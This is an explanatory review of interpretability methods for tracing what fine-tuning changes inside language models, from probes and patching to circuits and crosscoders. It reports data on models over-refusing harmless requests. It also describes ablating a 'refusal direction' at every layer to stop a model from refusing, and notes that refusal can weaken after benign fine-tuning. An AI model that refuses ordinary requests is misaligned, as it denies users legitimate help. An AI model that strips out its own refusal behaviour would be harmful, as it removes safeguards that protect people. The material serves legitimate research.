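# Internal causes of capability trade-offs after fine-tuning language models

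## What are the trade-offs, and what would count as their internal cause?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model. A developer collects a few hundred or a few thousand examples of what the model should do, then runs a training program that adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its output) until the model does it more often. Companies fine-tune models to answer in a house style, handle the documents of one trade, learn recent facts or refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning usually has unintended effects too. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may start refusing harmless ones. Another may learn new facts but get old ones wrong, or its answers may shrink to a single line. These capability trade-offs are fairly easy to measure from the model's outputs but harder to explain. Researchers who try to explain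 them look for what the training changed inside the model.

For example, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B, a small open chat model, on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs from biomedical articles that appeared after the model's release. Its accuracy on test questions about those articles rose by 21 percentage points, but its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose fulfilment a program can check, fell from 71% to 9%. When asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, the original model wrote 155 words in lowercase, while the fine-tuned model wrote one eight-word sentence that began with a capital letter.

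The training answers averaged about 30 tokens (word pieces), while the original models' answers usually ran to about 340. Yet across three models and two subject areas, scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU changed by less than half a point on average. The researchers scored that exam by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, so the model never had to write anything. Fine-tuning may have damaged the ability to follow instructions, or it may have taught a habit of terse answers that interferes with following them. Shi and colleagues favour the second explanation, but an IFEval score of 9% is consistent with either.

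### What a language model computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that many of these experiments use, has 32 layers. Each layer reads from the running vector at each token position and adds to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

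A layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: at the end of "The capital of France is", a head can bring over information from the position of "France". MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) transform the vector at one position without drawing on the others. In the notation of Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, layer $l$ computes

$$Z'_l = Z_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z_{l-1})), \qquad Z_l = Z'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z'_l)),$$

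where $Z$ holds the residual-stream vectors of all positions and Norm rescales them. The plus signs are what make the inside of the model open to experiment. Because each component only adds something to the stream, a researcher can subtract one component's contribution, or replace it with the contribution from another run, and let the rest of the model carry on.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then gives token $i$, with logit $s_i$, the probability $e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, stopping when it reaches a special end token. This loop produces all the behaviours at issue. A refusal usually shows in the first few words, and a recalled fact shows in the tokens of a name or a date. The length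 of an answer depends on when the program picks the end token.

### What fine-tuning rewards

A base model is the product of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example prompts paired with the answers the model should give. Many chat models also go through preference training, which uses judgements about which of two answers is better. An aligned model is a chat model that has learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers often fine-tune such a model again for their own purposes.

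For a prompt $x$ with the training answer $y$, SFT minimises a loss that Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write in its standard form:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds 0.11. Training nudges the weights in whatever direction lowers the sum. (Shi and colleagues divide by the number of tokens, so that a long answer does not outweigh a short one.)

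The loss formula does not distinguish between the content of an answer and its form. A one-sentence biomedical answer trains the model to state the fact, to omit any preamble and, if the training answer includes the end token, to stop there. The loss also has no term for prompts outside the training data. How the fine-tuned model responds to a request for a letter therefore depends on which weights the biomedical answers changed and what else those weights do.

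Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and, for a weight matrix $W$, learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the model uses $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16 (the width of the thin matrices), LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead, less than 1% as many. With this restriction, LoRA gained 5 points on the new facts and lost 14 on general benchmarks in the experiments of Shi and colleagues, while full fine-tuning gained 15 and lost 28. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also found that LoRA forgot less after a single task. After several tasks in a row, however, LoRA forgot more, which the paper attributes to strong new directions that LoRA tends to add to the weight matrices and that accumulate from task to task.

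### How researchers score refusal, recall and length

Measuring refusal takes two rates. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Testers measure over-refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous. *XSTest* (2023), an early suite of such questions, traced many false refusals to single words and phrases that had come to trigger refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation between the two rates across 21 open models (r = −0.03), so models that refused more harmless requests did not tend to answer fewer harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark and still produced unsafe content for 12% of the toxic ones.

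Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Searching for phrases such as "I can't" misses cases where the model lectures and then helps, so most researchers now have another language model label the answers. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses four labels: refusal, deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, its two judge models agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases. Al Hasan and Biswas had their judges decide whether the content was unsafe, and the judges gave similar figures for over-refusal but substantially different ones for harmful compliance. A difference of a few points in harmful compliance between two models may therefore mean little unless the same judge scored both.

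Closed-book recall is the ability to answer a factual question from the weights alone, without documents or search. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) grades each answer to 1,000 such questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its headline score is the harmonic mean of the fraction of all questions answered correctly and the fraction of attempted questions answered correctly. If fine-tuning makes a model more cautious, it attempts fewer questions, and its score can change even if its knowledge does not. Long answers can also affect the score, because the grading model graded inconsistently when replies hedged or added unrequested detail to the right name.

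A model can answer a question wrongly because its weights don't contain the fact or because it fails to recall a fact they do contain, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two. To test whether models had stored a fact, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave them the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether they could supply it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 did so for 95–98% of the facts. But when asked about the facts in different wordings and in both directions (at which club Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club), without being able to reason first, the same models failed on 25–33%.

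Length seems simple to measure. Shi and colleagues report the median number of words, and *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports the mean number of tokens, capped at 1,000, over 300 prompts that each ask for a very brief summary. Such figures are most useful for comparing versions of one model on the same prompts. Refusals are usually short, so a model that starts to refuse more often will give shorter responses on average even if its other answers have not changed.

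### Four things that may have happened inside

A behaviour may change after fine-tuning because the training erased the information it relied on. The information may instead remain, but later layers no longer use it. Or later layers may still use it, but a competing response has grown stronger and determines the output. The training may also have built something new that interferes with the behaviour.

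An invented example shows why we cannot tell from behaviour alone which of these causes is responsible. A model correctly identifies element 74 as tungsten. A hospital then fine-tunes it on helpdesk transcripts in which the agent often says "I don't know", and the model now gives that reply when asked about element 74. For simplicity, the first token can only be "Tungsten" or "I". The logit for "Tungsten" is the strength of the tungsten signal in the middle layers, times the weight with which later layers read it, plus the contribution of any component formed during fine-tuning.

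| | Signal | Reading weight | New component | Logit of "Tungsten" | Logit of "I" | Probability of "Tungsten" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| Information erased | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| Present but unused | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| Competing response wins | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 12% |
| Something new built | 4 | 1 | −4 | 0 | 2 | 12% |

In every row of the table, the answer after fine-tuning is wrong and the probabilities are the same, but the rows call for different repairs. If the signal is gone, the hospital would have to teach the model the fact again, but if a competing response is overriding the signal, it would only need to make "I don't know" less likely. The table simplifies real models, in which a signal can weaken without disappearing. A new component may also act by strengthening a competing response, in which case two of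 the descriptions are true at once.

Changing the prompt can narrow down the possible causes a little. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that gives the model only the first token of the correct answer and has it produce the rest, with wrong first tokens as a control. If a model completes a long name from the correct first token but does worse from a wrong one, it probably still held the name. Researchers have to look at internal states to narrow down the causes further.

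The explanation for a change after fine-tuning can differ from one behaviour to the next within the same model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after its chat training. Internal states carried factual knowledge in almost the same places in both versions (correlations of about 0.98 and up), but the refusal direction differed. This direction is the vector in activation space along which states differ between harmful and harmless requests. An abstract titled *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that a single fine-tune on worked reasoning reused some of the base model's features and suppressed others, and that the gain in reasoning did not need the suppression. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, search directly for directions that differ between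 the base and fine-tuned models. This suits cases such as a planted false fact, where one would expect the fine-tuned model to contain something the base model lacked.

The ambiguity also occurs outside invented tables. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) describes pairs of LoRA models trained on identical answers. One model in each pair got its output format from an ordinary instruction, such as "answer in JSON", and the other from a made-up code word. Both learned the task almost perfectly. Zhou then transplanted each model's late layers onto the base model's early layers to measure how much of the late layers' effect depended on the early layers they had trained with. The dependence was greater in the code-word models, by 5.6 logits on one base model and 4.2 on another, which shows that models trained to give the same answers had divided the computation between their layers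 differently.

### Three causal claims, and a test for each

"This component caused the change" can mean that the component causes the behaviour in the fine-tuned model, that a change in the component caused the change in behaviour, or that particular training data caused the change in the component. Published work often shifts between these claims, though each needs its own experiment.

In the letter-writing example, if removing one attention head from the fine-tuned SmolLM3 brought back letters of 150 words, that would be good evidence that the head drives the short answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the two standard experiments. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it, a procedure called ablation, makes the behaviour disappear. It is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. To test sufficiency, researchers copy the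 component's activity from a run that contains the relevant information into a run that lacks it, and check whether the behaviour appears. This is a form of activation patching.

Decoding a property from a model's internal states is weaker evidence than either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If a classifier can predict from a layer's states whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes it. If altering the states changes the refusal rate, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the states are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model out of refusing). Showing that some alteration would have made the model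 refuse a particular prompt supports a conclusion about that prompt only.

Experiments on the fine-tuned model alone cannot show that the imagined head explains the change. Its weights may be the same as before, and the difference may come from an earlier layer that now sends it a different signal. Sun and colleagues make this objection to much existing work, since a component can look decisive because it gathers or amplifies the output of other components. Researchers can test for this by putting the head's old weights into the fine-tuned model to see whether the long letters return, and its new weights into the original model to see whether the letters get shorter. Sun and colleagues run the second kind of test, copying the weights of single heads and neurons from a fine-tuned model into its base model.

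In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) took models fine-tuned on factual questions and restored the most-changed weights to their original values. In some cases, closed-book accuracy rose by more than 10%. This is direct evidence that changes in the weights had done harm, but the reset covers many weights at once and doesn't isolate any particular head or MLP. In Zhou's transplants, the late layers of one maths model worked about as well on the base model's early layers as on their own, while those of several instruction-following models lost much of their effect. If a transplanted head does nothing in the original model, it may therefore depend on another component that training changed along with it.

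Testing whether the training data caused a trade-off requires retraining the model. For example, to test whether the short biomedical answers made SmolLM3 terse, one would retrain the original model with the same settings on the same questions and facts, but with longer answers. Luo and colleagues ran retraining experiments on abstention, the habit of declining questions that have no answer. They statistically estimated which 2.5% of training examples had the most influence on abstention, changed those examples, and retrained with the examples in the same order. They then compared the results with those from making the same changes to randomly chosen examples. Deleting the selected examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting their answers shifted abstention in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The result can therefore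 depend on how the experimenter changes the examples, and finding no effect from deleting them does not rule them out as a cause.

Others have applied the same logic to facts and to refusal. *DATE-LM* (2025) removes the ten highest-ranked training examples for each planted falsehood and counts how often the retrained model still repeats it. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety training with and without an explicit statement of refusal in the answers, and finds that models trained with the statement refuse more harmless requests. Like the experiments of Luo and colleagues, these link data to behaviour without examining the component in between. Including that component would require inspecting the suspect head in every retrained model. It would also require several retrained models for each version of the data, because results vary with the random seed. When Cao and colleagues repeated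 each of their fine-tunes with three seeds, harmful compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and in one case by 26, even with the same model and data.

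## How do researchers look for what fine-tuning changed?

To find what fine-tuning changed, researchers usually start by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and saving some of their internal states, typically the residual-stream vector after each layer at one or two token positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, each vector holds 4,096 numbers, so nobody can read it directly. Probes, directions and the logit lens turn the saved vectors into a few readable quantities. With steering, ablation and patching, researchers alter a state while the model is running and record how the output changes.

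### Linear probes

To fit a linear probe, a researcher needs labelled prompts, a layer and a token position. Cao and colleagues collected 720 harmful and 720 harmless requests and kept 288 of each for evaluation. On the rest they fitted a logistic regression for every layer. The fitting program searches for a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ that make the score

$$s = w^\top h + b$$

high for states $h$ from harmful requests and low for states from harmless ones. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns the score into a probability.

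They did this at two positions. The first is the last token of the request, where the model can draw on the whole request. After the request come a few fixed chat template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. The second position is the last of these, where the model computes the first token of its answer.

The probes sorted the evaluation requests almost perfectly, so accuracy left little room to compare models. Cao and colleagues therefore measured how far apart the two groups of scores lay. The separation $d'$ is the difference between the group means divided by the pooled standard deviation. With groups of equal size, means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and variances $v_1$ and $v_0$, that is

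$$d' = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sqrt{(v_1 + v_0)/2}}.$$

Suppose that before fine-tuning, harmful requests score 3 on average and harmless ones −3, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups. Then $d'$ is 6/1.5 = 4. After fine-tuning, the harmful requests average 0 and nothing else has changed, so $d'$ is 2. The probe's retention is the new $d'$ divided by the old one, or 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold at zero missed about 2% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning and misses half of them after. But a random harmful request still scores higher than a random harmless one 92% of the time. This percentage is the AUC (or AUROC), another common measure of separation.

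*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) computes $d'$ from the AUC as $\sqrt{2}\,z(\mathrm{AUC})$, where $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The two versions agree when both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. Otherwise they can differ, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Laubrock's version also has a maximum, 3.64 for 100 pairs of statements, so it cannot distinguish between two very large separations. Its advantage is that it applies equally to a model's own answers. Laubrock uses the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other as the score, which allows a comparison between the information a probe recovers and the information the model's answer reflects.

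### Frozen and refitted probes

After fine-tuning, a researcher can apply the old probe unchanged to test whether it can still recover the property from the model's states, or fit a new probe on those states to test whether any linear readout can.

In a simplified example, states have only two coordinates and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In the original model, the average states for harmful and harmless requests are 4 units apart along the first coordinate, so a probe fitted to that model uses this coordinate and gives a $d'$ of 4. Fine-tuning then rotates the difference by 60 degrees, to 2 units along the first coordinate and about 3.5 along the second. The frozen probe now gives a $d'$ of 2, while a probe refitted to the new direction gives 4. If fine-tuning had shrunk the difference to 2 units without rotating it, both probes would have given 2.

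A drop in separation on the frozen probe is therefore ambiguous until researchers refit the probe. Cao and colleagues compared frozen and refitted probes in models whose refusal had weakened. At the template's last token, the frozen probes retained a median of 0.38 of the original separation, and the refitted probes retained a median of 0.67. Part of the loss came from a change in the layout of the representations, but refitting did not recover the rest.

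Studies differ slightly in what they freeze. Before fitting a probe, researchers usually standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cao and colleagues froze those means and standard deviations along with the probe. Laubrock recalculated them for each version of the model, so that shifting or rescaling a coordinate in the same way for every prompt did not count as a change. Laubrock also trained probes on both the original and the post-trained model, and tested each probe on the other model.

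Both studies include controls. Cao and colleagues froze a second probe that detects whether a request is longer than usual, to see how much a readout unrelated to harm would change. Laubrock repeated the fitting with shuffled labels and kept texts from the same source together, so that a probe could not score well by recognising the topic.

### Directions from class means

A simpler way to find a direction needs no fitting program. Du and colleagues gave models true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. They saved the state at the last token of the prompt, in a layer that patching had picked out, averaged the states for each kind of statement and subtracted:

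$$t = \frac{1}{n_{\text{true}}}\sum_{\text{true}} h \;-\; \frac{1}{n_{\text{false}}}\sum_{\text{false}} h.$$

The result is a difference-in-means direction. If true statements average (3, 1) and false ones average (1, 1), the direction is $t$ = (2, 0), so the two differ, on average, only in the first coordinate.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced the mass-mean probe, which uses this vector as a classifier. The probe gives a statement the probability $\sigma(t^\top h)$ of being true. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) explains that the boundary between the two classes is the plane where $t^\top h = 0$. That plane passes through the origin, so the states have to be centred first. In the example, the raw products are 6 for the average true statement and 2 for the average false one, so the probe would classify both as true. Subtracting the overall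 mean, (2, 1), from the states changes the products to 2 and −2.

A logistic regression can use any combination of coordinates that separates the examples, including one that does so only by chance. A difference in means is less prone to this, but it ignores how the coordinates vary together and may separate the classes less cleanly. It also includes every average difference between the two sets of prompts, so the prompts should differ as little as possible apart from the property being studied.

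Researchers compare a direction before and after fine-tuning by computing it in both models and taking the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For refusal, Du and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute a candidate direction at every layer and token position, then kept the one that changed refusals most effectively when they intervened with it. Two models' refusal directions may therefore come from different layers.

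### The logit lens

A probe needs labels, but the model already contains a device for turning a state into tokens, the output matrix that produces the logits after the last layer. In the logit lens, the researcher applies that matrix early. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) gives the prediction at layer $l$ as

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and Norm is the model's final normalisation. The output is a ranking of the whole vocabulary for every layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The right continuation, C, enters the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and climbs to first place by the last layer.

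A researcher studying a lost fact could track the correct name in this way through both models. If it ranks first in the middle layers of the fine-tuned model but drops near the end, a competing answer has probably overtaken it. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) use the lens on whole test sets. They decode an answer at each layer, before and after fine-tuning, and score it with the task's usual measure, such as accuracy for classifying reviews as positive or negative.

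The logit lens works best when a middle layer already stores information in the same format as the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) traces the method to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist and finds that the method systematically favours some tokens over others. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned transformation for each layer, which makes the decoded predictions more accurate, but these transformations have to be trained.

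### Steering and ablation along a direction

Once researchers have a direction, they can intervene on it. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the state while the model runs:

$$\tilde h = h + \lambda t.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, Du and colleagues push a false statement towards the verdict TRUE, and with $\lambda = -1$ a true one towards FALSE. To ablate a direction, the researcher instead removes the part of the state that lies along it. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1, then

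$$\tilde h = h - \hat r\,\hat r^\top h.$$

For example, take $h$ = (5, 5) and $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8). The product $\hat r^\top h$ is 3 + 4 = 7, so the part of $h$ along the direction is (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose product with $\hat r$ is 0. Steering $h$ with $2\hat r$ instead gives (6.2, 6.6), whose product with $\hat r$ is 9.

To make a model refuse harmless requests, Du and colleagues add the refusal direction at the single layer where they found it. To stop refusals, they ablate it at every layer, since later layers could otherwise add it back. They apply both interventions at all token positions and measure the share of answers that open with a refusal phrase.

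For truth, they report the fraction of the possible change that steering achieved. This effect is $(\tilde P - P)/(1 - P)$, where $P$ is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over false statements before steering and $\tilde P$ is the same average after steering. If steering moves the average from −0.6 to 0.8, the effect is 1.4/1.6, or about 0.88.

Researchers can use the same tools to compare the original and fine-tuned models. They take the direction from the original model, steer the fine-tuned model with it, and check whether it works as well as the fine-tuned model's own direction. If it does, the later layers of the fine-tuned model still respond to the old direction.

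The added vector can't be too large, because a big enough vector in almost any direction will disturb the output. Laubrock measures its size in standard deviations of the states along the direction, with ±2 as the main test, and compares its effect with those of 100 other directions. Fifty of these are drawn at random, and 50 are differences between random halves of the same class. A direction counts as special only if its effect is larger than nearly all of theirs.

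Researchers also ablate whole components. Zero ablation sets the output of a head or MLP to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning in the model.

### Activation patching within one model

Removing a component destroys everything it carries. Patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which are both English statements about where a landmark stands and differ only in the landmark. Taking the first as the clean prompt, the procedure has three runs:

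1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal states.
2. Run it on the other prompt, the corrupted one, and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one state, say the output of one MLP at one position, with the saved state from the clean run.

The researcher then repeats the third run for each component, layer or position of interest. The score is usually a logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure, in part because it can also reveal components that work against the right answer.

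Suppose the clean run scores 3, the corrupted run −1 and the patched run 2. The share of the gap that the patch restores, in the form that *Test, then Route* (2026) uses, is

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{patched}} - S_{\text{corrupted}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = 0.75.$$

A value of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means it restored the clean score. Values outside this range are possible. A patch can also make both candidate answers unlikely, and the logit difference may not show this. *Test, then Route* therefore counts an answer as flipped only if the two candidates together keep at least 30% of the probability.

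The choice of corrupted prompt determines which part of the model's processing a patching experiment locates. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of a prompt that asks which city the Colosseum is in. Patching between this prompt and one that asks for the country would locate the components that handle the requested attribute, while patching from an Italian version would locate those that handle the language.

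Denoising copies clean states into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient for a behaviour, while noising copies corrupted states into a clean run to test whether the clean states are necessary. The two tests can identify different components. If a later component needs two earlier ones, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not recover it. If either earlier component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the behaviour, but corrupting only one does not break it. Patching in both directions therefore gives a more complete list of the components involved.

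### Patching between the original and the fine-tuned model

To study what fine-tuning changed, researchers keep the prompt fixed and swap states between models. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced this as cross-model activation patching. They ran a fine-tuned model on a prompt, saved the output of a group of attention heads and inserted it into the same heads of the original model on the same prompt. The formula keeps its shape, with the two models in place of the two prompts:

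$$R = \frac{S_{\text{original + patch}} - S_{\text{original}}}{S_{\text{fine-tuned}} - S_{\text{original}}}.$$

Researchers can also swap states from the original model into the fine-tuned one to find which states bring back a lost behaviour.

Models that descend from the same pretrained weights can often use each other's internal states, though this isn't guaranteed. Laubrock tests the assumption with model stitching, in which the lower layers of one version feed the upper layers of the other. When nearly all the layers came from one version, $d'$ stayed within 0.05 of that intact model's value in 15 of 16 cases. Laubrock also swaps the residual stream only at chosen positions, such as the text being judged or the question after it, and repeats this at 12 depths. The share of the $d'$ difference that each swap carries over shows where in the prompt and at what depth a change lies.

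Swapping states cannot distinguish a change in a component's own weights from a change in its input, so Sun and colleagues transplant weights instead. For an attention head, they replace only the query and output matrices, because in many models several heads share key and value matrices.

In a hypothetical example, a fine-tuned model ends a letter after the first sentence, while the original model keeps writing. The score at that point is the highest logit of any continuing word minus the logit of the end token. It is 4 in the original model and −1 in the fine-tuned model. Replacing one MLP's output in the fine-tuned model with its output from the original model raises the score to 1.5, which closes 50% of the gap. Restoring only that MLP's original weights raises the score to −0.5, which closes 10%. Most of the MLP's contribution to the change would therefore come from changes in the input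 it receives from earlier layers, so researchers should search those layers next.

Scoring a single token is a poor way to measure behaviour that has to last through a long answer, so Sun and colleagues measure instruction following from the model's internal states. They average the difference between states with and without the instruction to get a direction, then score a patched model by how closely its state at one chosen layer and position aligns with that direction. The score's reliability depends on the direction, which they choose by testing how well steering with it restores the behaviour.

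### Edge attribution patching

Patching every component separately is slow because it takes one run for each combination of prompt and component, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). There are far more connections than components. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads and one MLP in each of its 32 layers, so it has more than half a million pairs of an earlier and a later component. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) proposed edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of patching every connection.

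Let $e$ be the vector that one component sends to another and $L(e)$ the score as a function of that vector, with everything else left to follow. Patching the corrupted vector into the clean run changes the score by $L(e_{\text{corr}}) - L(e_{\text{clean}})$. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

$$L(e_{\text{corr}}) \approx L(e_{\text{clean}}) + (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \nabla L(e_{\text{clean}}),$$

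so the estimated effect is the change in the vector times the slope of the score:

$$\Delta L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \nabla L(e_{\text{clean}}).$$

The clean and corrupted runs give the change for every sending component. One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the slope at every receiving component. Estimating $\Delta L$ for each connection then requires only multiplying two vectors. EAP ranks the connections by the size of $\Delta L$, averaged over many prompts, and keeps the top ones.

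Suppose $e$ has two coordinates and the score is $L = e_1^2 + 2e_2$. The clean vector is (2, 1) and the corrupted one (0, 0.5). At the clean point the slope is $(2e_1, 2)$ = (4, 2), and the change in the vector is (−2, −0.5). EAP estimates

$$\Delta L = (-2)(4) + (-0.5)(2) = -9.$$

Real patching gives $L(0, 0.5) - L(2, 1) = 1 - 6 = -5$. The estimate has the right sign but is nearly twice as large, because EAP uses only the slope at the clean vector, and the slope flattens toward the corrupted vector.

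Syed and colleagues found errors of this kind in a small model that completes Python documentation. EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in real patching effects and overestimated them by about a factor of two on average. A slope of zero causes a worse error, because EAP then gives a score of zero even to a connection that matters. A common refinement, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean conditions. In the example, the average slope along the straight line is (2, 2), so the estimate becomes −4 − 1 = −5, which is exact.

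EAP thus shortlists connections, which researchers then need to check by actually patching them. Li and colleagues did this in their fine-tuned models. They made corrupted inputs by masking the words that carried the answer, then patched the 400 highest-scoring connections. Performance fell much further than when they patched 400 random connections. When they replaced the mask with other tokens, they got similar rankings (correlations of about 0.7).

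The scores measure how important a connection is in one model, not how much fine-tuning changed it. Li and colleagues measured change separately by comparing each head's attention pattern before and after fine-tuning, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The layers that changed most were often not the ones with the highest EAP scores. Sun and colleagues used the first-order shortcut to quickly estimate the effect of transplanting each weight change, multiplying the change by the slope of the score with respect to that weight.

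### Choosing and testing a circuit

To get a circuit from a ranked list of components, a researcher chooses a cutoff and shows that the components above it can perform the task. Prakash and colleagues used a simple memory task in which the prompt lists the objects in seven boxes and the model has to name the object in one of them. They began with path patching, which changes what one component sends to another while every other component receives the original signal. For each path, they measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They first found the attention heads that acted directly on the output, then the heads that fed into those, and so on back through the model. This process identified 90 heads in four groups.

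Next they pruned the circuit, keeping a head only if it improved the circuit's performance by at least 1% when some of the other heads were missing. This condition was meant to keep redundant heads from hiding each other's contribution. It left 72 heads. Finally they tested the circuit by replacing the output of every other attention head with its mean and leaving all the MLPs in place. The original Llama-7B got 66% right both with all its heads and with only the 72, so the circuit's faithfulness, which is its accuracy divided by the full model's, was 1.0. Random circuits of the same size got almost nothing right.

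In one study, researchers took the circuit from the original model and tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions. Faithfulness was between 0.88 and 0.97, so those heads accounted for most of the fine-tuned models' performance. Low faithfulness would have suggested that the models relied on new or different heads.

Researchers need to run the circuit, because it can contain most of the right components and still fail to reproduce the model's behavior. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) examined a well-studied circuit that a small model uses to predict who receives an object. The smallest circuit from edge attribution patching (EAP) that contained at least 90% of the known components had a faithfulness of 0%. A single missing connection can stop the rest of a circuit from working.

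### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

All the methods so far require researchers to choose a behaviour or property to look for, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can reveal differences that nobody thought to test. Models pack more features into a state than it has coordinates, so a single coordinate rarely has one meaning. An SAE therefore rewrites the state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. It computes an activation for every feature, sets all but the largest few to zero, and rebuilds the state by adding up the active features' vectors. Training adjusts those vectors until the rebuilt state is close to the original. Researchers can apply an SAE trained on the original model to the fine-tuned one and look for features that become more or less active, provided the SAE still rebuilds the new states well.

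A crosscoder learns one set of features for both models at once. In the notation of Kassem and colleagues in *Delta-Crosscoder*, the states $x^{\text{base}}$ and $x^{\text{ft}}$ for the same token give shared activations

$$z = \mathrm{BatchTopK}\Big(\tfrac12\big(W_e^{\text{base}}x^{\text{base}} + W_e^{\text{ft}}x^{\text{ft}}\big)\Big),$$

from which two separate decoders rebuild the states:

$$\hat x^{m} = W_d^{m}\,z \quad \text{for } m = \text{base or ft}.$$

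BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. Training minimises the squared error of both reconstructions. Each feature $i$ ends up with one vector per model, $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{ft}}$, and their lengths show where the feature matters:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}}\rVert}.$$

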